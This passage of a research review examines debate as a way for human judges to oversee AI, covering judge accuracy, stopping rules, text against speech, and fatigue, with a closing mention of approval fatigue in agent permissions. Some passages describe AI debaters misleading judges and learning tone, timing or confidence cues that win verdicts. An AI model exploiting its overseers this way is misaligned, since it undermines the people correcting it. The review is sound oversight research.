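Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part with human evaluators, so their criticism casts doubt on whether ordinary training produces such misleading arguments, but not on how often people accepted them within three minutes. Those error rates are still a reason to be wary of giving a judge one persuasive argument, a long source and very little time.

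### Letting the judge decide

Michael and colleagues set no time limit. Their 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, were 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six of the researchers and a master's student. The judge began by stating a probability for each answer. After each round, the judge could comment or ask questions, then gave new probabilities and either ended the debate or asked for another round.

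In early trials, the debaters decided when to stop. Those debates often ended too soon because the honest debater overestimated how clear the case was. Judges were sometimes still confused about basic points that nobody had addressed.

The final design produced these results, with GPT-4 as the AI debater and consultant:

| Protocol | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Bits per round | Average score |
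|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 0.09 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 0.01 | −1.24 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 0.00 | −1.20 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 0.01 | −1.16 |

The ten-point gap between human debate and human consultancy is only just significant (p = 0.04, or 0.049 after allowing for differences between judges). The difference in the number of rounds is much more certain. With AI debaters, accuracy did not differ significantly between the two protocols. Ambiguous and faulty questions probably limited accuracy to about 92.5% under any protocol.

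Bits measure how far the judge moved towards the correct answer. A judge whose confidence in the correct answer rises from 50% to 100% gains one bit, and a judge who rises from 50% to 75% gains 0.58. A judge who falls from 50% to 10% loses 2.3 bits, so one confident mistake can cancel out several good verdicts.

This helps explain how judges in human consultancy could be right 74% of the time and yet gain almost no information. A judge with that accuracy who always claimed to be 74% sure would gain about 0.17 bits per session, or 0.04 per round. The actual figure was 0.01 per round, so overconfidence seems to have cancelled most of the gain.

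About 35% of the text that GPT-4 quoted in debates repeated earlier quotes, compared with 3% for human debaters. Judges of the AI debates kept asking for more rounds but learned little from them.

### What another round is worth

Judges in this study received an hourly wage, and a leaderboard ranked them by their average score:

$$S = \log_2(p^*) - 0.05\,t$$

Here *p*\* is the final probability that the judge gave to the correct answer, and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The first term rewards honest probabilities. Suppose a judge believes an answer is 80% likely. Reporting 80% gives an expected score of 0.8 × log₂(0.8) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2), or −0.72. Reporting 95% to look decisive gives −0.92, because the penalty for being wrong is larger. The second term subtracts 0.05 bits for each extra round, to represent the judge's limited time and attention.

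A judge whose honest probability for one answer is *p* can expect a score, before the charge for rounds, of

$$V(p) = p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

For example, *V*(0.8) is −0.722. The judge should ask for another round if it is likely to raise this expected score by more than 0.05.

Suppose a judge is 80% sure that the contract does not allow a price rise on gloves, and a key definition is still missing. The judge thinks the next round has a 2 in 3 chance of raising that figure to 90% and a 1 in 3 chance of lowering it to 60%. (The average has to be 80%. A judge who expected to become more confident on average should be more confident already.) The expected gain is

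$$\tfrac{2}{3}(-0.469) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-0.971) - (-0.722) \approx 0.09$$

This is more than the charge of 0.05, so the judge should continue.

Now suppose that both debaters have begun to repeat themselves. The next round is equally likely to move the judge to 85% or to 75%:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-0.610) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-0.811) - (-0.722) \approx 0.01$$

The judge should stop.

In both examples, the judge would choose the same answer whatever happened in the next round, and would still have an 80% chance of being right. Another round can improve accuracy only if it might change the verdict. For example, a judge at 60% might have equal chances of moving to 90% or 30%. At 30%, the judge would switch sides and be right 70% of the time, so expected accuracy would rise from 60% to 80%. The score also rewards rounds that only refine the judge's confidence. Those rounds are worthwhile if someone will use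 the stated confidence, perhaps to send doubtful cases to a second judge, but otherwise they waste the judge's time.

Michael and colleagues set the penalty at 0.05 because they thought a judge who was 90% confident would still benefit from a round that raised confidence to only 92%. That is true if the rise is certain, but a judge who was certain of reaching 92% would already be 92% confident. If confidence is equally likely to rise or fall, it has to move by about 7.5 percentage points to justify the penalty for a judge at 90%, about 10 for one at 80%, and about 13 for one at 50%. The rule may therefore have encouraged judges to stop sooner than the researchers intended.

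These calculations cover only the next round. A round that merely raises a good objection may be worth having because the reply in the following round will settle the question, so a judge who weighs each round separately will sometimes stop too soon.

### Stopping too soon and too late

Inattention played a part in 38% of the wrong verdicts in human debates. The researchers also recorded other faults, and one debate could have several. In 25%, the judge ended the debate after a single round. In another 8%, the judge changed sides and stopped at once, so nobody could reply to the new reasoning. In 29%, the dishonest debater played on a false intuition that misled the judge. In 46%, the honest debater failed to use important evidence.

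There were only about 24 wrong verdicts, so the 25% is about six debates and the 8% about two. If an extra round had corrected all eight, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 89%. The benefit would probably be smaller, since some of those judges would have stayed wrong. The researchers did not report how many correct verdicts came after one round, so it isn't clear that stopping early made judges less accurate. Judges may have stopped early mostly on easy questions and been right nearly every time.

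In one debate that the researchers picked out, extra rounds led the judge to the correct answer. The question was why a Russian spy had sold weapons to some Cubans, and the correct answer was that he wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats. After the opening statements, the judge gave the wrong answer a 70% chance, complaining that the honest debater's evidence did not mention weapons. In the next round, the debater pointed out that it did. The judge apologised, moved to 60% for the correct answer and asked how the scapegoating had worked. After a third round, the judge gave the correct answer 99%.

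If this judge had stopped after one round, a lapse of attention would have led to a wrong verdict and a score of −1.74. Continuing twice took 0.10 off the score, which ended at about −0.11. Stopping after the second round would have produced the right verdict, but the judge would have switched sides at the last minute, without the other debater being able to respond.

Michael and colleagues suggest that judges stopped early because the penalty of 0.05 per round did not account for the effort of reading another round. But in consultancy and with AI debaters, judges continued for about four rounds on average, while gaining far less than 0.05 bits from each. They would have scored higher, at −1, if they had entered 50% at the start and stopped. People don't seem to be good at predicting how much they will learn from the next round.

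### Making judges slow down

As a remedy, Michael and colleagues propose a compulsory extra round after the first one, and another whenever the judge changes sides. They also suggest a larger reward for being right, but they tested neither idea. An extra round would add only a little over a minute of reading, since a round of human debate averaged 1,319 characters. A limit on the total number of rounds would stop an indecisive judge from going on forever.

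A compulsory round also affects the debaters. When the judge chooses when to stop, debaters never know which speech will be their last, so there is always a risk that the opponent will reply to a false claim. If the debate has a fixed end, a debater can save a false claim for the final speech. Requiring two rounds and letting the judge stop at any point after that preserves most of the risk. But the extra round could also lead some judges to abandon a correct verdict, as happened to the weaker of Khan and colleagues' LLM judges after the second round. Anyone who introduces the rule should record the judge's probability before and after the compulsory round and count the changes in each direction.

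An extra round is no use if the judge doesn't read it. Liu and colleagues' minimum viewing times, based on a reading speed of 600 words a minute, are a simple safeguard. Most people read far more slowly, so the rule stops judges from clicking straight through but hardly delays those who are reading. A minimum based on 200 words a minute would hold up many honest readers, who might start doing something else while they waited. Parrish and colleagues found no significant link between time spent and accuracy, which is another reason to keep the minimum low. It should apply to each speech separately, because a judge who lingers over the opening may still skip the reply.

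Some people will wait out the timer without reading, and others will finish too fast to have read the text if the software lets them. Liu and colleagues excluded the implausibly fast readers. It is best to set the cut-off before anyone sees the verdicts, so that no one is tempted to choose one that improves the results. Outside an experiment, the excluded cases still need a decision, so they have to go to another judge. A long run of very fast verdicts is more suspicious than a single one, which may only mean that the case was easy.

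Parrish and colleagues tested attention more directly. About 10% of the cases in their one-turn study were checks with an obvious answer. In the conditions with quotes, for example, the wrong answer came with quotes or an argument from a different question. They removed the 6.2% of judges who scored below 60% on at least five checks. These checks can catch someone who sits through the minimum time without reading, but they are so easy that a judge who reads half the debate will probably pass.

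Shorter text can also help keep people's attention. When Carro and colleagues had a person discuss a question with two LLMs before deciding, they limited responses to 50 words over three turns, partly for this reason. Any rule will work badly if judges lose money by following it. An hourly wage, like the one Michael and colleagues paid, at least removes the incentive to hurry. If payment per case is unavoidable, the rate should be based on the time a careful judge needs, which researchers can measure in a pilot without a time limit.

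## Text or speech

No published experiment appears to have given judges the same debates in text and in speech and compared their accuracy, so it is unknown whether listening helps them judge better. It might make them slow down, because they can't skim a spoken debate. The nearest evidence comes from studies of people who rated chatbot responses, argued with an AI system or tried to spot lies.

### The same responses, read and heard

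*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) reports the closest experiment, which used 100 conversations between people and chatbots, each with two alternative responses to the latest message. One group of raters read the responses, and another heard a synthetic voice read the same words aloud. Both groups got the responses one after the other and read the earlier conversation as text. Listeners had to play each clip to the end once and could then replay it.

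The researchers recruited 106 people and excluded 12 who preferred a nonsensical response to a coherent one in an attention check. The other 94 each rated 20 pairs of responses. They scored each response on a slider from 1 to 100 with the numbers hidden, then chose a winner or declared a tie.

| | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per pair | 79 seconds | 136 seconds |
| Average session | 27 minutes | 47 minutes |
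| Difficulty, out of 5 | 2.45 | 2.50 |
| Extra points for a longer response (per standard deviation of length) | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| Average gap in ratings when the rater chose a winner | 41.7 points | 27.9 points |
| Reliability of one rater | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Reliability of about nine raters | 0.74 | 0.81 |

Reliability here is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the responses and not from the raters. Values above 0.75 are conventionally considered good, and it took the average of about nine raters to reach that level in either text or audio. Reliability did not differ significantly between the two, and ratings stayed stable across the session in both.

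For each of 100 pairs of responses, Broukhim and colleagues identified which response readers rated higher on average and which listeners did. The two groups favored the same response in only 53 pairs, about as many as expected by chance.

Much of the disagreement between readers and listeners may be noise. In a follow-up analysis of 30 prompts, the researchers randomly split the raters within each channel into halves. The two halves agreed on 54% of pairs among readers and 56% among listeners. Readers therefore agreed with each other hardly more often than they agreed with listeners, although the halves were small and so noisier than the full groups. In many pairs, the two responses were probably about equally good. Agreement between the channels rose when both groups had a clear favourite.

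Whether people read or heard the responses did seem to matter for some prompts. In a separate test, the effect varied from prompt to prompt by more than chance would explain, and the largest reversals suggest how this could happen. When one prompt asked for an interesting fact about fish, readers preferred a response with three facts (82 points to 48), while listeners preferred one with a single fact (91 to 58). One listener complained that the longer response had gone off course.

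Another prompt asked for a six-month wrestling storyline. One response told a livelier story but crowned its champion after three months and broke off partway through. Readers rated it below the other response (45 to 73), but listeners preferred it (90 to 73). Its structure was easier to check on a page than in 72 seconds of narration. In a third case, a model had added an invented piece of dialogue to the end of a sensible recommendation. Readers rated that response about the same as the other one (68 to 66), perhaps because they could skip the dialogue. Listeners had to hear it all and rated the response far lower (34 to 75).

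The wrestling example is the most worrying for debate, because the listeners overlooked a failure to follow the prompt. The third example is more encouraging for speech, since a judge who has to hear every sentence may notice a flaw that a reader would pass over. Both are extreme cases that the researchers picked, so they don't show how often either happens.

Length swayed listeners less than readers, but the difference was only just significant (p = 0.045) and seems to depend on the voice. The researchers replayed 30 of the prompts in three other synthetic voices. The two slowest voices, at 131 and 144 words a minute, had the weakest length effects, at 3.0 and 1.8 points. The fastest, at 200 words a minute, had the strongest, at 6.7 points, more than the 5.3 points for text on the same prompts. Perhaps people mind a long response less when it goes by quickly. Only 15 to 17 people heard each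 of these voices, and the voices differed in more than speed. Even so, relying on audio to remove length bias would be unwise.

Both groups rated the second response about 2.6 points higher than the first, but Liu and colleagues' judges tended to side with whoever spoke first. A random order is therefore as necessary in speech as in text.

The main limitation is that Broukhim and colleagues measured preference rather than accuracy. Their prompts had no known correct answers, the two responses did not argue with each other, and language models had written the responses to be read rather than heard. The experiment suggests that the choice of text or speech can change which response people favour, but it doesn't show whether readers or listeners are right more often.

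### How long listening takes

The main synthetic voice in that experiment spoke at 158 words a minute, about as fast as people telling stories about their own lives. In *I Told You So!* (Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer, 2026), the average statement had 252 words and lasted 95 seconds, or about 159 words a minute.

At that speed, a 900-word debate takes 5.7 minutes to hear. Reading it takes 4.5 minutes at 200 words a minute and 3.6 minutes at 250, so listening adds one or two minutes per debate. Under a five-minute limit, someone reading at 200 words a minute could read 1,000 words, but a listener would hear only 790 and miss the end of the last round.

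Listeners in Broukhim and colleagues' experiment took 1.7 times as long as readers, a larger gap than these speeds suggest. At 158 words a minute for listening and 200 for reading, the responses themselves would take only 1.3 times as long to hear as to read. Both groups also spent time on the earlier conversation and the ratings, which should have narrowed the gap further. Listeners had to answer an extra question about audio quality, and in 23% of trials they went back to the first clip after hearing the second. The readers were probably also skimming. If so, text saved time partly because judges read less thoroughly than they should have.

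Finding a sentence in an earlier argument also takes longer in speech than in text. A reader can do it within a few seconds, but a listener who remembers only which 150-word speech contained the sentence may have to replay up to 57 seconds.

Faster playback could remove most of the difference, since the fastest synthetic voice already matched someone reading 200 words a minute. A pilot would need to test whether judges can follow a closely reasoned argument at that speed.

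These figures assume the same words in text and speech, but people use more words when they speak their own arguments. Jain and Wang (2026), in *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation*, analysed 957 debates between 203 business students and an AI opponent. The students used about 263 more words per debate when they spoke than when they typed. The average across both was 375, which implies roughly 510 words spoken and 250 typed. When speaking, the students also repeated themselves more but covered a wider range of ideas, even after the researchers adjusted for length.

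The students chose whether to speak or type, so the channel may not have caused all of this. However, 92% of them used both at some point, and the analysis compared each student's spoken debates with their own typed ones. Jain and Wang measured the range of ideas, not the quality of the arguments.

This matters most if the debaters are people, or if the judge asks questions aloud. An AI debater can write the same 150 words whether the judge reads or hears them. But words that suit a reader may not suit a listener, who can't look back and may need to hear a key quote twice. If both channels have the same word cap, repeating the quote leaves less room for everything else.

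### Understanding a spoken argument

In the best-known psychology experiment comparing written and spoken messages, from 1976, Shelly Chaiken and Alice Eagly gave people an easy or a difficult version of a message in writing, on audiotape or on videotape. People understood the difficult version better and found it more persuasive in writing. They understood the easy version about equally well in every form, but found it most persuasive on video.

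Kasper and Morris, in *The Effect of Presentation Media on Recipient Performance in Text-based Information Systems*, also found that 24 business lecturers and graduate students understood messages better when they read them as email than when they heard them. But the participants did not find the spoken messages more difficult. Broukhim and colleagues' listeners also rated their task as no harder than the readers did. People may therefore not notice that they take in less when they listen, so asking judges whether they can follow a spoken debate is a poor substitute for measuring their accuracy.

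If speech weakens difficult arguments more than simple ones, it may often put the honest debater at a disadvantage. In the dispute over surgical gloves, the misleading claim about clause 12 is easy to grasp by ear, but the correction takes three linked steps. A listener who misses a step is left with the simple, wrong answer. This is an inference from studies of single messages, and nobody has tested it in a debate. In some disputes the false argument is the complicated one, and speech might then help the honest side.

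The one recent persuasion experiment with spoken AI arguments is too small to settle the question. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 try to change people's minds about statements such as "Social media are making people stupid." In the audio version, 24 people had a four-turn conversation with the model, with clips of at most 30 seconds and a transcript on screen. Their beliefs moved significantly more towards the model's side than those of a control group who discussed an unrelated topic (p = 0.002).

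The same was true of 32 people who had the conversation in text. Most such statements have no correct answer. The result shows that spoken AI arguments can persuade people who also have a transcript. Moore and colleagues did not test speech against text, so it does not show that speech is more persuasive.

### Can a judge hear a lie?

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) tested a common argument for live testimony, that people can tell from a speaker's manner whether to believe them. It combined the results of 206 reports, which covered 24,483 judges in total. In a typical study, judges saw or heard strangers make short statements, half of them lies, and decided which were true. They were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

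| What the judge got | Correct judgments | Statements judged true |
|---|---|---|
| Video without sound | 50.5% | 52.2% |
| Audio only | 53.0% | 58.8% |
| Video with sound | 54.0% | 56.3% |

Silent video was almost useless to judges. In the experiments that compared channels directly, judges who read a transcript did better than those who watched silent video, and did not differ significantly from those who heard audio or watched video with sound. Most of the little that people could detect therefore seems to have come from the words.

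Bogaard and colleagues repeated the comparison with 246 people, each of whom judged eight statements in one channel. Averaged across truths and lies, accuracy was 50% with audio, 49% with a transcript and 47% with video and sound, and the differences were not significant. But no group did better than guessing, so accuracy had little room to fall in any channel. Judges in debates are often right more than 80% of the time, so a channel that interferes with their reasoning could lower their accuracy much more.

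Voices carry useful information about some questions. People in *FriendBench* (2026) judged how well two speakers knew each other. They were right 49.9% of the time from text, which was no better than chance, 56.3% from audio and 60.9% from video with sound. How people talk to each other partly reveals how well they know each other. But how a debater sounds has no bearing on whether a contract allows a price rise, and an AI debater's synthetic voice does not reveal nervousness.

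People may also be too ready to believe what they hear. Bond and DePaulo found that judges believed statements more often in video with sound than in transcripts, but the difference between audio and transcripts was not significant. Bogaard and colleagues found no difference in credibility between the channels they tested. In Broukhim and colleagues' study, listeners rated chatbot responses about 6 points higher than readers did, but rating a response highly is not the same as believing it.

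If speech makes claims easier to believe, it should reduce judges' accuracy more in consultancy than in debate, because a debate judge has to disbelieve one of the two sides.

### What the judge can do in each channel

| | Text | Recorded speech | Live speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go back to an earlier point | At a glance | By replaying the clip | By asking the debater to repeat it |
| Search for a word | Yes | No | No |
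| Compare two quotes | Side by side | From memory, or by replaying both | From memory |
| Question a debater | Between rounds | Between rounds | At any moment |
| Clues apart from the argument | Response time | Voice and delivery | Voice, delivery and hesitation |

Being able to compare quotes is probably the most important of these, because judges in the hidden-text experiments relied heavily on quotes. In the glove dispute, a reader can look at schedule 3 and the definition of "equipment" side by side to check that they fit, but a listener has to remember the exact wording of schedule 3 while hearing the definition.

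Michael and colleagues designed their software around such comparisons. One panel showed the debate, and another listed all the quotes so far in the order they appeared in the story, so judges could see how the quotes fitted together even if the debaters had revealed them in a different order. Highlighting marked which words came directly from the story. Speech would need a substitute for that highlighting, such as a separate voice that reads only verified quotes, because otherwise a debater could make a paraphrase sound like a quotation.

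The main advantage of live speech is that the judge can interrupt. A manager who hears an adviser dodge a question about clause 12 can object before the adviser moves on. But asking questions between rounds did not help the judges in Khan and colleagues' debates, so interruptions may add little when an opponent can already object.

Speech could be more useful in consultancy, but text has advantages there too. After reviewing their sessions, Michael and colleagues advised judges to ask the consultant to expand particular quotes, identified by line number. They also suggested describing how the opposite answer could be true and asking the consultant to disprove it. A judge can make the second request aloud, but the first is much easier with the quotes on the screen.

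Interruptions also make the process harder to control. A judge may cut off one debater more than the other, so equal word limits no longer give both sides an equal chance to make their case. No two judges hear the same debate, because each asks different questions, and this makes it difficult to tell whether a wrong verdict was due to the judge or to how the debate went.

### What timing and voice give away

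A leak is a clue, outside the arguments themselves, about which side is wrong. Michael and colleagues found that dishonest debaters often took longer to write their speeches, presumably because it is harder to argue against the evidence. A judge who watched the speeches arrive could have used this delay to guess the answer, so the software showed the latest speeches only after both debaters had submitted them.

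An experiment that let judges use the debaters' delays as a clue would overstate how well people can judge arguments. The clue would also be unreliable outside the experiment, because an AI debater might need no extra time to defend a wrong answer. If judges relied on delays, training on their verdicts would reward a debater for answering at whatever speed looked honest.

In text or recorded speech, differences in response time are easily hidden by holding back both replies and releasing them together. In a live conversation, the judge hears every pause. The system could prepare each answer in full and then wait for a fixed time before speaking, but the conversation would feel less natural, and naturalness is one of the reasons for having it aloud.

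Voices can also affect a verdict without revealing anything about the truth. When listeners in Broukhim and colleagues' study rated a clip's sound quality one standard deviation higher, they rated the response about 7.8 points higher, more than twice the effect of length. This may be partly because people who like a response rate its sound more generously. Still, it would be risky to give one debater a clear, pleasant voice and the other a poor one.

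Giving both debaters the same voice may cause a different problem. In another follow-up, a single voice read out both sides of the conversation that came before the responses. Ten of the 22 listeners then gave almost the same rating to everything, compared with two of 23 when the user and the chatbot had different voices. The researchers could not tell whether the single voice had bored the listeners or the group was unusual. It is sensible to use two distinct voices of similar speed and quality and to assign them at random, so that neither voice goes with the correct answer more often than the other.

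Who controls the delivery also matters. If a debater writes text and a separate program reads it aloud, training can affect only the words. A model that produces speech directly could also learn which tone, pace or show of confidence wins verdicts. This would give it more ways to exploit the judge that would be hard to find in a transcript.

Video adds still more of these irrelevant clues. Bond and DePaulo found that judges watching silent video believed 47% of statements by speakers with a special reason to be believed, against 54% for other speakers. In audio, the speakers with a special reason did not sound any less honest. Debaters always have a reason to be believed, so an honest but anxious human debater could lose votes on camera. The textbook chapter *Characteristics of Persuasive Settings* (2016) advises that speakers whom the audience likes are most persuasive live or on video,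 while less popular speakers do better in writing or audio. Giving an AI debater an animated face would probably lead judges to weigh its appeal more heavily relative to its argument.

Judges can also reveal information when they speak. An adviser who hears doubt in a judge's voice knows which point to reinforce. Michael and colleagues advised both judges and debaters to hide their frustration, which is much easier in writing.

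### Choosing a channel

Text is the best default, especially when the verdict depends on quotes, numbers or several linked steps. It is faster, lets the judge check exact wording, and reveals less about the speaker. The best argument for speech is that it prevents skimming, but listeners can still be inattentive. In Broukhim and colleagues' study, listeners failed the attention check about as often as readers did (13% against 9%, not a significant difference). Setting a minimum viewing time for text is an easier way to guard against skimming.

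Anyone with a strong reason to prefer speech should first compare the channels on debates with known answers, randomly assigning judges to text, speech, or speech with a transcript and giving them all the same recorded arguments. If judges were right 88% of the time in text and 78% in speech, about 220 verdicts per channel would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a 5-point drop would take about 770 per channel. These figures assume that verdicts are independent, so more would be needed if each person judged several debates.

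Confidence also needs checking separately for text and speech. In Broukhim and colleagues' study, listeners declared a winner after a gap of 28 points on average, compared with 42 for readers. A rule that sends verdicts below 75% confidence to a second judge may therefore send too many or too few if the threshold was set using text and then applied to speech.

Speech with a transcript is the better choice when the judge finds it hard to read from a screen or needs to question a single adviser live. The transcript should stay visible, with the verified quotes marked, and the judge should be able to pause the audio and reread earlier parts. Nobody has shown that judges are as accurate with this combination as with text alone, but it removes the need to remember exact wording.

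Speech alone suits only short, simple arguments when the judge cannot look at a screen. When a dispute is about how something sounds, such as whether a recorded caller seemed to be under pressure, the judge needs to hear the recording, but the debaters can still argue in writing.

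## How many cases one judge can take

Reading a 900-word debate and reaching a verdict takes about six minutes, so one person could judge ten debates an hour, or 80 in a working day. No published debate experiment appears to have measured how accuracy changes over a session, so the evidence has to come from studies of other repetitive work, such as rating chatbot responses, triaging patients by telephone or approving the actions of AI agents.

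### What people mean by fatigue

People call several different problems fatigue, and a break helps with only some of them.

Loss of vigilance means missing rare events more often as time passes. Suppose the purchasing manager checks an AI system's answers about supply contracts, and 5 in every 100 are wrong. In the morning the manager catches four of the five, and in the afternoon only one. If the manager never rejects a correct answer, accuracy falls only from 99% to 96%, even though the manager now misses most of the errors. Debates are less exposed to this problem because one of the two debaters is always wrong, so the judge isn't watching for a rare event.

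Drift towards the default means choosing, after many decisions, whatever takes the least thought or seems safest. A loan officer's default is usually to refuse. Someone checking AI-written answers will probably drift towards accepting them, and a consultancy judge will probably drift towards believing the adviser. A debate has no obvious default, but a tired judge might side with whoever spoke first, or with the answer that seemed more likely before the debate.

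Unlike a tired judge, a judge who rushes could still work carefully but has a reason not to, such as pay per case, boredom or wanting to go home. Rest won't remove that reason, though better pay rules might.

Each problem should leave its own pattern in a judge's record. Practice belongs in the comparison because it also makes people faster.

| | Time per case | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of vigilance | Similar or shorter | More missed faults, without more false alarms |
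| Drift towards the default | Usually shorter | More when the default is wrong, fewer when it is right |
| Rushing | Shorter, sometimes too short to have read the text | More of every kind |
| Practice | Shorter | The same number or fewer |

The patterns can overlap, since a judge in a hurry may simply accept everything.

### Why debate experiments do not show it

The most recent studies with human judges, by Carro and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, gave each participant a single debate. Carro and colleagues did this so that one debate could not influence the verdict on the next. Neither study can therefore show whether judges tire over several cases. Their judges had no earlier debates to tire them or to give them practice.

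Earlier experimenters used the same judges repeatedly but did not report whether accuracy changed during a session. The workload was probably too light to reveal much change. Khan and colleagues' 21 judges averaged about 45 verdicts each over the four weeks of the main experiment. Michael and colleagues' 19 participants averaged about 22 judging sessions each over roughly seven months. They could take their turns whenever they liked, so one debate might stretch over several sittings. They also learned the right answer after each debate, which could have helped them improve and so hidden any decline.

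The error analyses allow a rough estimate of how much tiredness could lower accuracy. Inattention contributed to errors in about 3% of Khan and colleagues' debates, and in about 0.5% the judge accidentally selected a different answer from the one their written explanation supported. If tiredness doubled the rate of these slips, accuracy would fall from 88% to about 84.5%. The same calculation for Michael and colleagues' human debates, where inattention was more common, gives a fall from 84% to about 78%. These estimates leave out any effect of tiredness on the judge's reasoning.

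An experimenter would need about 1,500 verdicts from fresh judges and 1,500 from tired ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 88% to 84.5%. Khan and colleagues collected 3,315 verdicts across their first eight experiments, but that total includes consultancies, and few of the judges may have been tired.

### Faster verdicts, steady ratings

The closest measurement comes from Broukhim and colleagues, whose participants each rated 20 pairs of chatbot responses in text or audio. Participants sped up over the session. If the trend was steady, readers spent over 40% less time on the last pair than on the first, and listeners spent about a quarter less. Listeners had to play every clip to the end, which limited how much time they could save.

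Average ratings hardly changed over the trials. The estimated drift for listeners was 0.03 points on a 100-point scale for each standard deviation of trial number (95% confidence interval −1.0 to 1.1), and the trend for readers did not differ significantly. Broukhim and colleagues concluded that people had become more efficient and were not trying less hard.

They may be right, but stable ratings do not prove stable accuracy. A debate judge might read the first ten debates carefully and then toss a coin for the next ten. If answers A and B are each correct half the time, the judge will choose A about half the time in both sets, even though accuracy drops to 50% in the second. Likewise, a rater who stops reading and moves the slider to random points around the usual average will show no drift.

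Broukhim and colleagues checked attention only at the start, before raters had time to get tired or bored. They could still look for a decline, even without right answers to compare against, by testing whether each person's later ratings agree with other people's as well as the earlier ones do. Random ratings would lower that agreement even if the average rating stayed the same.

### The parole board

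The most famous evidence for decision fatigue comes from Israeli parole hearings. In 2011, Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso analysed 1,112 rulings by eight judges. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after a food break. Danziger and his colleagues suggested that tired judges fell back on the default, which was to refuse.

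Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard soon questioned whether the order of cases was random. They reported that the board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. Those prisoners were less likely to win parole whatever the time of day. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they accounted for whether prisoners had a lawyer.

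Andreas Glöckner later showed by simulation that sensible planning by judges could produce much of the pattern. Favourable rulings took about seven minutes and refusals about five. Suppose a judge can tell roughly how long a case will take and has six minutes left before lunch. The judge can fit in a likely refusal but will leave a likely release until afterwards. The last cases before each break will mostly be refusals, even if the judge isn't tired.

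Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) note in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* that the critics mainly thought the effect was overestimated. An unpublished replication found a weaker effect, and later studies of courts have had mixed results.

Even if the effect is real, it is weak evidence about accuracy, because nobody knows which prisoners should have been paroled. A parole decision is also closer to accepting or rejecting one answer than to choosing between two debaters. Glöckner's point applies more directly to debate judging. If judges can choose their next case, they may leave long debates for another day, and the verdicts at the end of a session will come mostly from short, easy ones. Accuracy could then appear steady even though the judges were getting worse.

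The theory behind many early claims, ego depletion, is also in doubt. It holds that using self-control leaves a person with less of it for the next task. *No Evidence of the Ego-Depletion Effect across Task Characteristics and Individual Differences* (Lurquin, Michaelson and colleagues, 2016) reported a preregistered test that found no sign of the effect after one of the most widely used depletion tasks. People may still tire for other reasons, but there is less reason to assume that each decision uses up some of a limited supply of self-control.

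### Nurses, loan officers and radiologists

*An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles from healthcare, finance, courts and other workplaces. Andersson and colleagues are sceptical of this kind of evidence because most researchers looked for patterns in existing records without saying in advance what would count as fatigue. Almost any trend over a day can then be read as fatigue, since a tired doctor might order more tests to be safe or fewer to save effort.

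To avoid this problem, Andersson and colleagues had a journal approve their hypotheses and planned analysis before they obtained the data. They studied 174 specialist nurses on a Swedish medical advice line, who use a five-level scale to rate how urgently each caller needs care. They predicted that tired nurses would give more urgent ratings and would more often choose the rating they usually gave for the caller's type of complaint.

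The best test compared nurses in the early afternoon, when the morning and afternoon shifts overlapped. Nurses on the morning shift had worked for an average of 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had worked for little more than half an hour and taken about four. Both groups received calls from the same queue in effectively random order.

Nurses at the end of their shift made nearly the same choices as the other nurses. They rated calls 0.07 of a level more urgent on average. Their odds of choosing their usual rating were 1.07 times as high (95% credible interval 0.94 to 1.20), which is a rise of less than two percentage points, though the data are compatible with a rise of up to about five. Ratings just before and just after a break were also similar, and the small differences were in the opposite direction from the one predicted. In all four tests, the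 data were at least 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect.

In the same records, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning, 19.3% at around six in the evening and 21.1% at around midnight. The rise is probably due to different patients calling at different times, partly because ordinary clinics have closed. A less careful analysis would have attributed it to fatigue.

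Telephone triage is among the jobs in this literature closest to debate judging. The nurse listens to an incomplete account, asks questions and picks one of a few answers. A typical call lasts 6.6 minutes, about as long as it takes to judge a 900-word debate. But the nurses had software to guide them, they averaged nearly five minutes between calls, some of it for paperwork, and nobody was trying to mislead them. Andersson and colleagues measured which ratings nurses chose, not whether the ratings were right, so they could have missed careless errors in both directions.

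*Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* (Baer and Schnall, 2021) found a different pattern in 26,501 loan applications at a major bank. Credit officers approved fewer loans around midday than early or late in the day. Baer and Schnall estimated that the bank would have collected another $509,023 in one month if officers had kept to their early-morning approval rate. Approvals recovered later in the day, so fatigue cannot simply have built up with every decision, though lunch may have relieved it. The applications may also have differed by time of day, as the nurses' calls did. Judging a loan resembles consultancy in that the officer hears mainly from someone who wants a yes, but the officer's default is to refuse.

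Breast screening is a better test of vigilance, because fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer and follow-up tests reveal many of the mistakes. In a 2024 paper, Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues studied 360 specialists who read mammograms from more than a million women. The specialists did not miss significantly more cancers as they worked through a batch. They got faster and raised fewer false alarms, which looks more like practice than fatigue. Reading a mammogram doesn't involve following an argument, so the result is little evidence of how long people can do that. But it shows that trained people can keep finding rare faults for longer than laboratory experiments on vigilance would suggest.

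### Approving an AI agent's requests

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, such as writing and running code, and often ask a person's permission before a risky step. Approval fatigue is the person's tendency to stop reading these requests and grant them anyway.

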